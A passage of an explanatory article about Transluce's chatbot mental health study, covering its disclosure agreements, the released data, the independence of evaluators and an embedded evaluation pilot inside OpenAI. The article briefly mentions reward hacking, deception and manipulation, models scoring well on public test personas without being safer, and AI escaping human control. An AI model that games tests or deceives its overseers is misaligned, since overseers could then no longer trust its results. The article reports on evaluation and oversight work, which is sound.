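Transluce could keep funders out of its reports and still give a company some control over publication in return for access. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* partly addresses this possibility. Transluce classes bad responses to mental health crises as behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers, for example, whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in a reasonable time and whether publicity would help people choose a safer product. For security vulnerabilities in public systems, it generally waits no more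 than 60 days after telling the developer before publishing.

If Transluce signs a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access, that agreement can override its normal practice.

Transluce signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for the mental health study and published a template of them. The template is better evidence of what the companies could review than a general promise of independence, although it may not show changes that an individual company negotiated. The most important thing to check in such an agreement is whether the company can only review a draft to point out confidential information or mistakes, or also has a right to approve it, which would let the company block publication.

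AI developers sometimes have the right to approve what an outside evaluator publishes about their models. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the account before it was published. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the account, so readers at least know that OpenAI could have had text removed.

### Who can check the data

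Transluce released the transcripts, the judges' results, the personas and the rubrics in a dataset called SimMH-Chat. Outside researchers can score the same transcripts with another automated judge, or ask clinicians to read a sample. Reading 200 randomly chosen conversations would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If one of the study's judges had scored a behaviour wrongly in 10% of all conversations, researchers could use a sample of that size to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify a seriously unreliable judge, though not to settle a small difference between two models.

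Researchers can also reuse the personas with any model that is still available. This should become easier if Transluce releases its evaluation tools. Sarah Schwettmann, its chief scientist, told Axios that Transluce planned to make them open source by the end of 2026 and hoped to adapt the approach to other subjects, possibly including eating disorders, manipulation and political persuasion. As of 5 December, it was unclear whether any of the tools had been released.

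Some parts of the study remain hard to check. Outsiders can't compare MHUsage, the released descriptions of the usage patterns, with the original chats. They also can't repeat the app comparison in the same way unless the companies give them similar access. Because the personas and rubrics are public, developers can train their models on them. A future model might then do well with these 157 simulated users without being much safer for anyone else. For similar reasons, Transluce's disclosure policy allows it to keep some test material private.

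### Whether cooperation compromises the work

A company can influence an evaluation without editing it, because an evaluator that wants access again next year knows the company can refuse. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove this pressure. The pressure could affect choices that each look reasonable, such as which behaviours to call a grey area or whether to begin with the progress or the remaining failures. Transluce's announcement begins with the progress, but an evaluator under no pressure might have done the same, so outsiders can't tell from the finished report whether the pressure had any effect.

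In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same criticism of the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. On this view, independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence, not on whether its staff are honest. Many outsiders would probably hesitate if they learned that 38% of an evaluator's revenue came from employees of companies it tests. This is a good reason to want confirmation from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

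Defenders of cooperation can reply that the companies hold evidence nobody else has. Without information from real chats, researchers largely have to guess how people in crisis write to a chatbot, and a study built on bad guesses isn't much use, however independent it is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, but the point also applies to mental health, where a hidden router or filter can change what a suicidal user reads. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to do such evaluations inside AI companies.

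Refusing to cooperate with companies wouldn't produce the missing evidence either. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing currently relies on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators. An evaluator that turned down all privileged access would know less, though it would look more independent.

Some such work is possible without the companies, however. Without any special access, Cantor's and Kirgis's teams both learned something important about how apps differ from APIs, though their conversations were far less varied than Transluce's. The usage patterns are much harder to replace.

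The cooperation probably helped this study more than it hurt it. The central comparison between old and new models didn't depend on it, and the finding about apps was unflattering to the companies that made that finding possible. Although it wouldn't solve the funding problem, a legal duty to give qualified researchers access would be better still, because evaluators would no longer have to worry about being invited back.

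### The embedded assessment at OpenAI

Transluce's ties with OpenAI have become closer since the study. On 13 November 2026, Transluce announced that some of its staff would work inside OpenAI for a six-week pilot starting in early December. They will examine the company's internal tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The pilot is not about mental health. Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire have similar pilots, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

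The terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce or its staff, but it covers the computing costs and has to approve the people who take part. Two months earlier, Transluce's chief executive and chief scientist had signed the forum's open letter on how such arrangements should work. The pilot meets some of the letter's conditions and falls well short of others:

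| | The open letter | The OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | Stays with the evaluator | Stays with Transluce |
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected internal material; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Time-limited, and only to protect a few critical interests such as privacy and security | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
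| Publication | Findings and evidence become public, apart from redactions | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go directly to a board committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment. Transluce plans to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers should be able to see where the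 limits mattered.

Altman made his promise on 12 September, nearly two weeks after the mental health study came out, so this pilot is unlikely to have influenced it. The concern is greater for future work, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. If Transluce tests ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis again, it may do so while hoping for more access from OpenAI.

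### How the companies responded

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not dispute the findings in their statements to Axios. OpenAI's representative said the report showed "encouraging progress" and that the company had more work under way with clinicians and researchers. Anthropic called such reports useful for learning where its safeguards work and where they can improve. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director at Google, said Gemini continues to improve but did not address any specific finding.

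The statements also didn't commit the companies to any specific change, such as how their models should handle a request for a farewell note. It is unclear whether any of them has since changed a product because of the study. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature came out in May, three months before the study. If a later model stopped writing farewell notes for suicidal users, it would be hard to know how much the study contributed, because the companies were already working on these problems and facing lawsuits over them.
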